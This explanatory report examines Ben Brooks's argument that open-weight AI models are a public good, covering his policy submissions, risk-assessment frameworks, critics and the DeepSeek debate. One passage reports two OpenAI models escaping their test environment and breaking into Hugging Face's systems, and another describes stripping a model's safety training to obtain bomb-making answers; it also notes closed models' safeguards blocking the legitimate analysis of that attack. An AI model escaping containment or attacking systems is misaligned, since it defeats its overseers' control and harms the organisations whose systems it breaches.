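# Ben Brooks's argument that open-weight AI models are a public good

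## Who Ben Brooks is and what open-weight models are

Ben Brooks is a technology policy specialist who argues that powerful AI models should be open by default, so that anyone can download, inspect and modify them. Most commercial models are instead closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access to it. Brooks has made this argument since 2023 in evidence to legislators, submissions to governments, essays and interviews. Its opponents include lawmakers who want to license or restrict the release of capable models, and AI companies that consider the most capable ones too dangerous to release. The dispute is over who controls a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on, and what happens if a model turns out to be harmful after it has been released and can't be taken back.

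### Career and interests

Before moving into AI, Brooks worked for companies whose products needed regulators' approval. OpenUK's profile *Ben Brooks* lists work on ridesharing at Uber, digital assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and drone delivery at Google's Wing, with dealings in more than 25 countries. Brooks set up Uber's regulatory advocacy function, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*.

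Ben Brooks came to AI through Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that its creators put online in 2022. A congresswoman wrote to the White House asking for export controls to stop its release. In *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Brooks recalls first approaching the model's team because of that dispute. Brooks became head of public policy at Stability AI, the British company that took over Stable Diffusion's development. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, then made Brooks a fellow from 1 September 2024 to study what legislation on generative AI means for open-source development. Brooks now heads public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German and American developer of visual AI whose team helped create Stable Diffusion, and remains an affiliate at Harvard.

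Two of these three employers release open models, which matters when reading Brooks's argument. He spoke for Stability AI, which published models and sold services around them, in the three texts that first set out the case: the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from a House of Lords inquiry; a written *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* from the same year; and Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US telecommunications agency that lists Brooks as its contact.

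Brooks produced his 2025 texts during the fellowship. In January, he and Michelle Fang of the AI computing firm Cerebras published *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy* in The Hill. He gave a Harvard lecture in March, *Open Source Lawfare* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), appeared on a podcast in May, *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), and published an essay in August, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He gave the a16z interview in his current job at Black Forest Labs, which has a clear interest in the outcome of the open-weight debate. In June 2026, its chief executive made the case for open models to the G7 in a speech that Black Forest Labs (2026) published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*. The company also signed the industry letter supporting open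 weights that Microsoft (2026) published that August.

The fellowship gave Brooks some distance from the industry, though Brooks came to it from one open-model developer and left it for another. Brooks's central position hardly changed, and restrictions on access are a "last resort" in the Stability AI comments, on the podcast and in the a16z interview. This consistency may reflect conviction or a steady professional interest, but neither affects whether the argument is sound. The interest matters more when a company reports on the safety of its own models, which is part of Brooks's job at Black Forest Labs.

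### Weights, fine-tuning and the hospital's choice

A current AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. To set them, the developer trains the model by running it over an enormous collection of text or images and repeatedly adjusting each number to reduce the model's errors. The resulting weights are stored in a file, which is most of what the developer paid for. Stability AI's larger language models had about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

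An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it without asking the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. It changes how a finished model behaves, for instance by teaching it the vocabulary of one profession.

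A hospital might want software to draft discharge letters from patients' notes. If it uses a closed model, it sends every set of notes to the supplier's servers and has to trust any promise of confidentiality. The supplier can also alter the model, raise the price or end the service. If the hospital uses an open model, it downloads the file, fine-tunes it on its own past letters and runs it on its own machines. No record leaves the building, and the model stays the same until the hospital changes it. Brooks and Fang mention patients' data in this context in The Hill. In the AI Frontiers essay, Brooks dismisses a closed supplier's assurances of privacy as "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of a system that the user runs.

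That independence also makes the hospital responsible for finding the hardware and staff, testing the letters for errors, and supplying whatever filters a closed supplier would have run. If somebody discovers a fault in the model, the developer cannot repair the hospital's copy.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than downloadable weights for a model to count as open source, including information about the training data and freedom to use the model for any purpose. Meta's Llama, one of the best-known open-weight model families, does not meet that standard. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point to restrictive terms in the Llama licence and to Meta's express right to revoke it.

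Brooks calls the dispute over the definition of "open source" a "tribal war" and avoids it, often saying "open source" where "open weight" would be more accurate. He told Frazier and colleagues that what matters to a government is that the weights are public, because a developer can then build the model into another system, modify it and inspect it.

This seems the right place to draw the line in a debate about risk, because anyone who downloads the weights gets everything that worries a regulator, whatever the licence forbids. The line is less useful for judging transparency. Researchers can use the weights to probe what a model does, but the weights reveal little about the data it was trained on. Stability AI itself told the US government that researchers need the training data to find the bias and omissions in it. Tan and colleagues report that the most powerful open models are still largely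 released without details of their training data.

Stability AI also warned against using a single definition for all purposes. It wanted a broad one for research and a careful, narrow one for any rule that triggers restrictions. It doubted that distinguishing open from closed models was much use for managing the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, since a single theft of a closed model's weights could be enough to create that risk.

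### What Brooks concedes

In the AI Frontiers essay, Brooks acknowledges that open models are harder to control than closed ones and, all else equal, more exposed to misuse and tampering.

Misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect because people run downloaded copies out of the developer's sight. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, notice a customer who keeps asking about pathogens and close that customer's account. Brooks accepts that such controls at OpenAI and Anthropic "measurably lower risk across several categories".

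Safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and further training can undo it, sometimes "with trivial ease". On the podcast, Brooks added that fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other tools may bring out abilities it did not show at release. Tests of the published model can therefore miss these abilities.

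A developer can switch off a closed model if it proves dangerous after release, but cannot recall the copies of an open model that are already on computers around the world.

Brooks repeated these points in the a16z interview, and Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, made much the same admission to the G7 leaders. In the interview Brooks also accepted that a model's built-in safeguards always leave some risk, which moderation in applications, the platforms that distribute content and law enforcement then have to reduce. Brooks called this "residual risk", a term that the Stability AI comments had used for what remains after technical and legal safeguards along the whole supply chain. Safety advocates, the researchers, groups and companies that want release limited because of possible severe harm, agree with Brooks that openness adds to the risk. They disagree about how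 large the added risk is, which Brooks would measure against what people can already do with existing tools, and about whether withholding the weights is the right remedy.

Critics of open-weight models disagree about which harm to fear. Brooks told Frazier and colleagues that national security officials worry about weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, while many legislators worry about deepfakes. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open model, in January 2025, discussion in Washington turned to competition with China. Brooks sees these shifting concerns as a reason to examine the objections more closely. That is a fair criticism of hasty bills, but several harms can be real at once.

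### Three camps

On the same podcast, Brooks divided the parties to the dispute into three camps. Some researchers and civil society groups think nobody understands these models well enough to build them, let alone release them. The "effective accelerationists", whose patron saint Brooks said is the investor Marc Andreessen, want to build the models and release them openly. A number of companies, researchers and organisations fall between the two, and favour building the models but being very cautious about releasing the weights.

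Brooks says he respects the first view and sympathises with the second, and finds each coherent on its own assumptions. His argument is aimed at the third, "build but withhold". People who hold it already accept that the technology is worth having, so the remaining dispute is over who may have it, and their answer leaves it with the few firms that can afford to build it. Brooks thinks they also assume, without examining it, that limiting access to the model is the main defence against catastrophe, and perhaps the only one. The AI Frontiers essay lists others who can stop an attacker, such as banks that block payments, security firms that close vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control the fertiliser or synthetic DNA a weapon-maker needs. Brooks also had a practical reason to focus on the third view. By August 2025, he saw OpenAI and Meta converging on a policy of open models behind the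 frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, and closed models at it.

The map is useful but coarse, and Brooks doesn't fit neatly anywhere on it. On the podcast, Brooks rejected the view that developers should "open source everything for all time", which rules out the purest form of the accelerationist camp. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, fits no better. It has published the weights of two language models, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access and widening access only when the evidence supports doing so. Brooks thinks governments should restrict access only when the evidence supports restriction. Both describe the evidence about dangerous capabilities as uncertain. Given that uncertainty, the company would hold the weights back while Brooks would allow their release, and much of the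 wider dispute is over which default to choose.

### In what sense a public good

"Public good" is this report's description of Brooks's case. The Stability AI submissions and the 2025 essay use the terms "critical infrastructure" and "critical technology". Others in the industry do use the phrase. Thinking Machines begins its paper with "Safe open-weight models are public goods".

In economics, a public good is something that one person's use does not diminish (it is non-rivalrous) and from which people cannot readily be excluded. Street lighting is a standard example. A public good in this sense doesn't have to be beneficial. A file that helped people make weapons could meet the definition as well as one that helped them write letters, which is presumably why Thinking Machines added the word "safe".

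Weights easily meet the first half of the definition. An article in Lawfare observes that a frontier model is computer code that anyone with access can copy endlessly at no cost, and the hospital's copy takes nothing from the next hospital's. This is true of closed models too. Publishing the weights meets the second half, because the developer can no longer stop anyone who has the file from using it. That same loss of control makes open weights impossible to recall, so the benefit Brooks argues for comes with the third of the conceded risks.

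Open-weight models can come with licences that restrict their use. The licences for Stability AI's releases prohibited a range of unlawful or misleading uses, and Brooks acknowledges in the AI Frontiers essay that frontier open models may carry limits on commercial or widespread use because they are so expensive. Law-abiding hospitals and start-ups will respect such terms, but criminals will ignore them, so a licence can exclude some of the people openness is meant to serve while doing little to stop the people safety advocates worry about.

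The more serious problem is that computing power is rivalrous, because a processor busy with one user's request cannot serve another's. Tan and colleagues therefore class frontier models as "impure public goods" or club goods. They compare the models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything.

How much this matters depends on the size of the model. Stability AI pointed out in 2024 that small open models run on ordinary hardware, including smartphones, and our hospital might be able to handle its letters with one of those. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. It uses only a small share of them at a time, which reduces computation, but the machine must still hold them all, which takes roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Few hospitals own such a machine. The term "public good" therefore fits frontier models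 worst, although these are the models Brooks most wants to be open, because most users would still have to rent someone else's computers to run the free weights. Renting has advantages over using a closed model, since the hospital can choose among hosts and take its fine-tuned weights elsewhere, but its records still leave the building, as they would with a closed model. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to fund the machines and upkeep before open models could work as public goods, which is a larger undertaking than declining to restrict them.

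## The case made at Stability AI, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, Brooks gave the US Senate's AI Insight Forum a list of benefits of open models and a short test for deciding when to restrict them. Stability AI expanded both in its March 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Under an executive order, NTIA was preparing a report on models with downloadable weights and would soon recommend whether to restrict them.

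### Five benefits

Brooks compared AI to the last generation of digital services, which deliver people's news and advertising through systems that outsiders cannot inspect or easily replace. Brooks expected AI systems to be just as hard to inspect and replace if a few firms kept the capable models to themselves.

With open weights, researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" instead of trusting the developer. Open weights also make it cheaper to enter the market. OpenAI had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, and Stability AI estimated that a new 70-billion-parameter language model would cost nearly $5 million. A start-up can avoid that expense by building on a published model. Outside developers can do safety work, for instance by fine-tuning a model to be less toxic. An organisation that runs its own copy, like the hospital with its discharge letters, keeps its data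 in-house and stays independent of suppliers. Many open models are also small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

Two of the supporting figures are weaker than they look. Stability AI cited a survey in which over a third of firms called sharing proprietary data a major obstacle to using language models, but the survey came from Predibase, which sold tools for fine-tuning open models. Stability AI also wrote that models of about 2 billion parameters may reach nearly half of GPT-4's performance. The footnote cites a four-option multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4 scored about 86%. Random guessing scores 25%, so a small model that scores 40% improves on guessing by only about a quarter as much as GPT-4 does.

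Brooks distinguished two kinds of safety for the senators. The first is making sure a product works as it should, and a bank that holds its chatbot's weights can test and correct the model before customers use it. The second is preventing deliberate misuse. Brooks concedes that the freedom to fine-tune makes this harder, so the safety benefit does not address concerns about misuse.

### What 78,493 variants show

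To show that outsiders build on open models, Stability AI counted the modified versions that third parties had published by February 2024 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It found 78,493 variants in 18 model families. For Meta's Llama, it counted 12,132 variants by 4,560 developers, downloaded 11.6 million times in total.

This is good evidence for the narrow claim that thousands of people who could never have trained Llama changed it and shared the result without needing Meta's approval.

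The count of variants is much weaker evidence of competition with OpenAI or Google. More than half the variants descend from BERT, a 2018 Google model that mainly classifies and analyses text and is no use for drafting a letter. BERT variants also make up about 90% of the downloads in the ten families Stability AI listed. The 258 variants of the company's own StableLM averaged about 72 downloads each. The count is also rough. The ten listed families add up to 79,735 variants, more than the stated total for all 18, though the company warned that inconsistent names made its figures approximate.

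All the Llama variants also start from weights published by one company, Meta. If Meta stopped publishing, the variants' makers could keep the weights they had but would get no newer ones. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), a study of activity on Hugging Face, reports sceptics' complaint that open developers do nothing to change the concentrated markets for chips and cloud computing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, also deny that open weights are a panacea for democratisation or innovation. The number of variants shows that developers often adapt models, but market shares or prices would be needed to show competition among the firms that train them.

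### Looking under the hood

A researcher with the weights can feed the model a sentence, record every intermediate number, alter some of them and see how the output changes, but usually cannot tell why the model answered as it did. Its behaviour is spread over billions of numbers that have no plain meaning on their own. Stability AI called a model's learned rules "complex and opaque", and Brooks told the senators that "interpretability remains a challenge".

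Brooks expected standardised performance tests to become essential for checking models. Most such tests only involve sending questions and reading answers, which a closed model's customers can also do. Open weights have real advantages for testing, though more modest ones than the image of an open bonnet suggests. Researchers do not need permission, nobody can cut them off for unwelcome findings, and the copy they test stays the same. They can also try fine-tuning away the model's safeguards to see how long they last.

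The image is least accurate for training data. Mozilla's 2026 review of 16 notable open releases found that none had published a full account of what data went into training and how the developer prepared it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues for the same reason that science needs fully open-source models, not just open weights.

### The test for restrictions

Governments were then sorting models by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in the American executive order and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. Stability AI called these coarse proxies for risk and proposed a test in four steps:

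1. Estimate the initial risk of catastrophic misuse from what the model can realistically do.
2. Measure how far technical and legal safeguards reduce it, which gives the residual risk.
3. Decide whether the residual risk warrants further intervention.
4. Weigh what a restriction would cost in transparency, competition and security.

The safeguards in the second step come in four layers. Developers filter training data and fine-tune the model to behave safely. Deployers, the firms that run a model as a service, screen requests and outputs, and mark generated images with invisible watermarks. Users face laws against fraud, hacking and other abuses. Platforms such as social networks detect harmful content and limit its spread.

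Someone who runs a downloaded copy can fine-tune away the first layer and has no deployer to supply the second, which leaves the law and the platforms. Both had gaps in 2024. Stability AI pointed out that no federal law made it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, and Congress did not close that gap until 2025. In the second step, a regulator therefore has to ask which of the four layers a determined attacker would still face, rather than simply count them all.

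The third step needs a standard of comparison, and marginal risk can serve as one. In 2023 Brooks had asked policymakers to begin with the "incremental risk" of misuse. In the NTIA comments, the idea moved to a footnote on the third step. The footnote says that marginal risk over existing technologies "could inform" the decision, and cites Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

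Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six parts. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would attack and how, then establishes how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to that risk, compared with both older tools and closed models, then considers how easily defenders could adapt and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions.

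The framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure how much open models add to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they found that open models add substantially to the risk of fake intimate images. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* similarly describes the evidence on biological and cyber risks as overstated, but acknowledges that people had already used open models to make vast amounts of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. This was awkward for Stability AI, which said its own image models accounted for up to 80% of all AI-generated imagery.

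### How the baseline changes the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, and each success costs its victims $1 million. Police and platforms stop 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, whatever tools the fraudsters use. A new open model would bring $5 million a year in benefits, and restricting it would eliminate all of them.

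| Best tool available to the fraudsters (invented figures) | Successes before police and platforms act | Successes afterwards | Successes that the open model would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Closed model | 45 | 18 | 2 |
| New open model | 50 | 20 | – |

The initial risk is 50 successful frauds and the residual risk is 20. Whether the regulator should restrict the same open model depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a search engine, release adds 12 frauds, or $12 million of harm. This exceeds the $5 million of benefits, so the regulator should restrict the model. Compared with a closed model already on sale, release adds $2 million of harm, so the regulator should allow it.

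Comparing release with a closed model can also favour restriction. If the closed model's filters worked so well that only 22 fraudsters succeeded with it, about 9 would get past the police and platforms. Release would then add 11 frauds, and the benefits would no longer outweigh the harm.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator ruling on one open release, while similar closed models stay on the market, should compare it with those models. If the regulator is deciding whether to control all capable models, the baseline should be a world without them. In both cases the baseline rises as better models come out, so an answer reached in 2024 will soon be out of date.

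The added risk also depends on who the attacker is. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the framework, told Tech Brew (2024) that an open model may add little risk if the attacker is a state, since a state may be able to build one anyway. The added risk is likely greater with criminals and smaller groups that could use a capable model but not train one.

### When a single misuse is too many

This calculation works for fraud, which causes many limited harms, but not for CBRN risk, where Stability AI conceded that a single theft or misuse could be unacceptable. The company therefore suggested that rules might cover any model weights without heightened security, including those of closed models.

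That suggested rule would apply to every open model with a serious CBRN capability, because nobody can put heightened security around a file that anyone may download. A closed model's weights might be stolen, but publishing them makes access certain. So by the company's own reasoning, a model that gave substantial help with such weapons should not be released.

Stability AI's case against restrictions on CBRN grounds therefore rested on the factual claim that models at the time gave no such help. The company saw "limited evidence" that open models materially increased the risk over tools such as search engines, and said the standard of proof for restrictions should be "higher than speculation".

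Stability AI had a legal argument for putting the burden of proof there. American export rules generally exempt published technology, and the company expected a licensing system for weights to face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. It quoted an appeals court's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein*, a case about publishing encryption software. The opinion is a weak precedent because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case.

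Waiting for proof also has a practical difficulty. Bommasani told Tech Brew that clear evidence of malicious use rarely accumulates. Investigators may know that somebody is interfering in an election but not who it is or whether they used a language model. A rule that takes effect only after documented harm could therefore be delayed indefinitely, and for a weapon capable of mass killing, the first documented case would come too late. The obvious alternative is to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Stability AI asked for public research on such evaluation, including tests of how well models withstand malicious fine-tuning, but it did not say what result should stop a release.

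### Harris, and Seger and colleagues

Safety advocates were making the opposite case in the same months. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, calls open models "unsecured". His *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023) argues that they deserve no exemption from the rules for other high-risk AI. One of his students installed "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features, on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers about bomb-making.

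Harris expects the worst abuse from organised groups such as criminal syndicates and terrorists. Few of them could train a comparable model, so publishing one gives most of them a capability they would otherwise lack. Harris compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, where limiting who has weapons is worthwhile even if nobody can abolish them.

The proposed remedy was a pause on new open releases until developers met a list of requirements. One requirement was that removing a model's safety features should not be much easier or cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. Developers would also need licences and would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Harris suggested that a model could be marked as higher risk if it met any one of several criteria, including a training cost above $100,000, more than 10 billion parameters or the ability to make highly realistic images.

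Brooks's position answers most of this. Those criteria would cover Stable Diffusion along with far more dangerous models, and they measure size or cost, while Brooks would measure residual risk. No open model of 2023 could have met the condition on removing safeguards, so the pause would in effect have been a ban. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* contains a similar warning about liability for downstream harms. Governments can also act directly against the fraud or the weapon if that is where the danger lies.

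Harris wants that too, and proposes measures close to Brooks's outer layers of defence, including labels for AI-generated content on social networks and better precautions at the companies that sell synthetic DNA. But Harris would build these defences before allowing more releases, arguing that platforms cannot yet detect AI-generated content reliably and that users can disable some open image generators' watermarks by deleting a line of code. Brooks would allow releases while the defences improve. Harris's argument is more convincing than Brooks's where the outer defences are clearly missing, as they were for fake intimate images. It is weaker for harms where nobody had shown that open models made much difference.

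Others have since taken positions similar to Harris's. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) proposes holding open and closed systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. The safe harbour would protect a university laboratory, but not the start-ups and small businesses central to Brooks's case.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has served software well and object only to open-sourcing some highly capable models that they expected soon. They argue that the risks of doing so may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release the weights of those models, at least at first. They also question the comparison with open-source software, which Stability AI relied on when it cited Linux and Android. Volunteers who find a flaw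 in Linux can usually write a patch, but a dangerous ability in a model is much harder to remove, and copies already downloaded would keep it.

Seger and colleagues look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers access to a closed model. Brooks could answer that the developer would still decide who gets access, and that this wouldn't help a hospital that wants to run its own system. That answer holds if the goal is independence from the developer, but only partly if the goal is safety research, which a well-designed access scheme could support. On the main question, the two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest, because Brooks told the senators that "existing AI" should remain presumptively open, while Seger and colleagues were writing about future models. Both positions could have been right in 2023, and they conflict only once a model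 arrives that might be too dangerous to release openly.

### NTIA's answer and California's bill

NTIA's report of 30 July 2024 found that the evidence on marginal risk was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions on weights were currently appropriate or that they never would be. *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes this central finding. NTIA adopted the comparison that Stability AI had recommended and, for the time being, the company's conclusion. It did not adopt a lasting presumption of openness, and it advised the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

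Three weeks later, Brooks (2024) cited the first half of that finding in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* to argue against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill did not mention banning open models, but Brooks argued that it would suppress them by requiring things that only the developer of a closed model can do.

Developers would have had to protect their models against misuse and harmful modification, although they have little control over a model once it is published. They would also have had to trace an AI system's actions back to the model behind it, which Brooks likened to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. Earlier drafts had required a "full shutdown" capability, even though people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over eight million times in one month. Harris, on the other side of the debate, had also observed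 that nearly all the rules worth having suit both open and closed models but are much easier for closed developers to follow.

Brooks's most serious charge was that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could use a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after spending $10 million to modify it. This overstates the bill, which required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Brooks himself complains in the same article about its hazy "reasonable" and "appropriate" standards. The final text also limited the $500 million test to cases such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, which is a marginal-risk test with public sources as the baseline. His complaint about uncertainty is stronger. The publisher of an open model can't correct it after a bad outcome, as the developer of a closed model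 can, and so must judge in advance what a jury will later call reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It covers both open and closed models but does not make developers control what other people do with published weights.

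## The case for openness at the frontier, 2025

In early 2024, the debate over open models was mostly about what American and European companies should publish. By January 2025, Chinese companies were publishing open models close to the frontier. The United States could still stop its own companies from publishing, but it could no longer keep capable open models out of circulation. Brooks began to ask whose open models the rest of the world would use.

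### DeepSeek and the articles in The Hill

Brooks and Fang published their article in The Hill on 12 January 2025, about a week before DeepSeek released R1. They thought politicians in Washington were focused on the wrong threat in wanting a "Manhattan Project" to stay ahead of China, and controls on chips and closed models to slow it down. They were more concerned that businesses and governments everywhere might build on the models China was sharing. Developers were already downloading Alibaba's models several million times a month. Chinese law requires such models to follow Communist Party doctrine, and products built on them could carry the same values.

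They made three proposals to the incoming Trump administration. The first was public investment in open models, perhaps through the sovereign wealth fund Trump had suggested. The second was a national strategy for AI adoption, which could include a dedicated coordinating body, faster permits and energy access for developers of open models, and a preference for open models in sensitive government work such as defence. The third was to avoid export controls or licensing for useful open models. They argued that evidence of catastrophic threats was limited and that Chinese companies would fill the gap.

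R1 made all this look prescient. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that it performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Brooks told Frazier and colleagues that DeepSeek had combined techniques other researchers had pioneered, which suggested that American companies had less of a lead to protect than they thought. DeepSeek said it had spent just under $6 million and used about 2,000 chips that US export rules did not cover when it bought them. If so, controls on chips might not hold back rivals either. Brooks acknowledged that critics believe DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips and much higher total costs.

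Senator Josh Hawley responded with a bill to ban importing AI technology from China, exporting it there, and conducting joint research, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. Brooks attacked the bill in a second article, in The Hill on 6 February. He objected that it would stop American developers from even downloading DeepSeek's models to study them, according to a passage preserved in the Open Access Tracking Project's *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall* (2025). Nobody can keep a published file out of China, so the export ban would also have hampered open releases by Americans. Brooks expected the result to be "a global reliance on Chinese technology".

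Brooks also pointed out that anyone can run R1 without DeepSeek's involvement, probe it and "unwind censorship" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). This is in tension with the January warning, because if developers can remove the censorship, Chinese models need not spread Chinese political values. Brooks concedes that the ability to modify open models also makes them riskier. Fine-tuning a model to discuss Taiwan works in much the same way as fine-tuning it to discuss explosives. The January warning still holds for people who use a model unmodified, and for undiscovered flaws.

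### The forecast against what happened

Chinese open models did spread. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, against 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of the French company Mistral's models, according to figures Brooks gave in AI Frontiers. In April 2026, Lohn (2026) told a US government commission on China that the United States had lost its lead in open models. Even major American companies were using Chinese models because they could run them on their own servers. Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describes American coding and legal AI companies doing the same. Censorship has not deterred users abroad either, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

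A case from July 2026 shows one reason open models appeal to users. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. It then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts.

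All this is good evidence that serious organisations use Chinese models, but it does not show what share of AI use those models account for. Counts of derivatives, like Stability AI's in 2024, cannot show that either.

The bigger difficulty is that the forecast was conditional. Brooks and Fang expected other countries to turn to Chinese models if the United States retreated from openness, and they warned above all against legal restrictions. No federal ban or licensing regime for open models took effect in 2025, yet Chinese developers took the lead. The threat of regulation may have discouraged some American releases, but OpenAI and Meta also had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and those reasons remain even if the government doesn't restrict open models. Of the three proposals, public investment now looks more important than the one Brooks has spent most of his effort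 defending. Xu similarly concludes that the United States has under-invested in open models.

The Chinese supply isn't guaranteed either. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Such controls could cut foreign users off from newer models.

### Sovereignty for whom?

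Brooks and Fang recommend open models because developers can run them independently of large suppliers. They end the same article by promising that open models can "establish lasting dependencies on U.S. talent, capital and industry". It is not obvious how the same models can both give developers independence and create these dependencies.

Suppose the hospital with the discharge letters is in Portugal and runs an American open model on its own machines. No supplier can cut it off, so in that sense it is sovereign. It would be just as sovereign with a Chinese model, provided the model had no hidden flaws. In two years, though, it will probably want a better model. If only American companies publish good ones, the hospital will have to wait for them, and in the meantime its staff will have built their systems around American tools. The two claims are compatible because the hospital controls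 its current model but depends on others for the next one.

They are compatible only if dependence means influence. Once the hospital has the file, Washington cannot threaten to take it away. Lohn says that cheap Chinese models reduce the leverage the United States would otherwise have as the world's technology supplier, and free American models would presumably reduce it too. A government that wants the power to cut other countries off should prefer closed models. A country that wants to produce its own AI without foreign help can build on American weights, but they don't provide the chips or the money to train a successor.

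Chips may lock users in more than weights do. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that developers have adapted versions of DeepSeek's V4 model to Huawei's processors, and warns that customers could come to depend on Chinese technology at every level. Customers could move the weights to other hardware, but at some cost.

People who depend on a closed model can lose access to it by government order, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut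 off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The interruption lasted only nineteen days, but a hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have had no notice of it and no say in when it ended. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could have carried on. This is the best evidence so far for Brooks's claim about dependence, and the cause was an order to the supplier rather than the supplier's own greed or neglect. It also points to an obstacle, because a government that would not let foreigners use a closed model is unlikely to let a company publish the weights of an equally capable one. Washington may therefore be least willing to allow the release of the models that foreign users most want to control.

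### The "poor cousin"

By August 2025, Brooks was arguing mainly with American companies. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones behind paywalls. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Brooks had already complained of a "poor cousin theory of open source", under which companies may publish a model as long as it is well behind the frontier or too small to matter. The AI Frontiers essay turns that complaint into a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

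1. Frontier AI may become indispensable to the economy, as its developers predict.
2. If open models always lag behind, everyone will depend on a few firms for systems they cannot inspect, adapt or control.
3. That dependence would make AI less trustworthy, less helpful and less secure.
4. Governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce.
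5. The evidence about frontier AI falls short of that.

Brooks concludes that governments should allow powerful open models by default and promote their development. The fourth and fifth premises count against a law that forbids publication, but they give OpenAI no reason to publish GPT-5. The companies themselves chose to keep open models behind the frontier, and changing that policy requires something beyond Brooks's argument, such as money.

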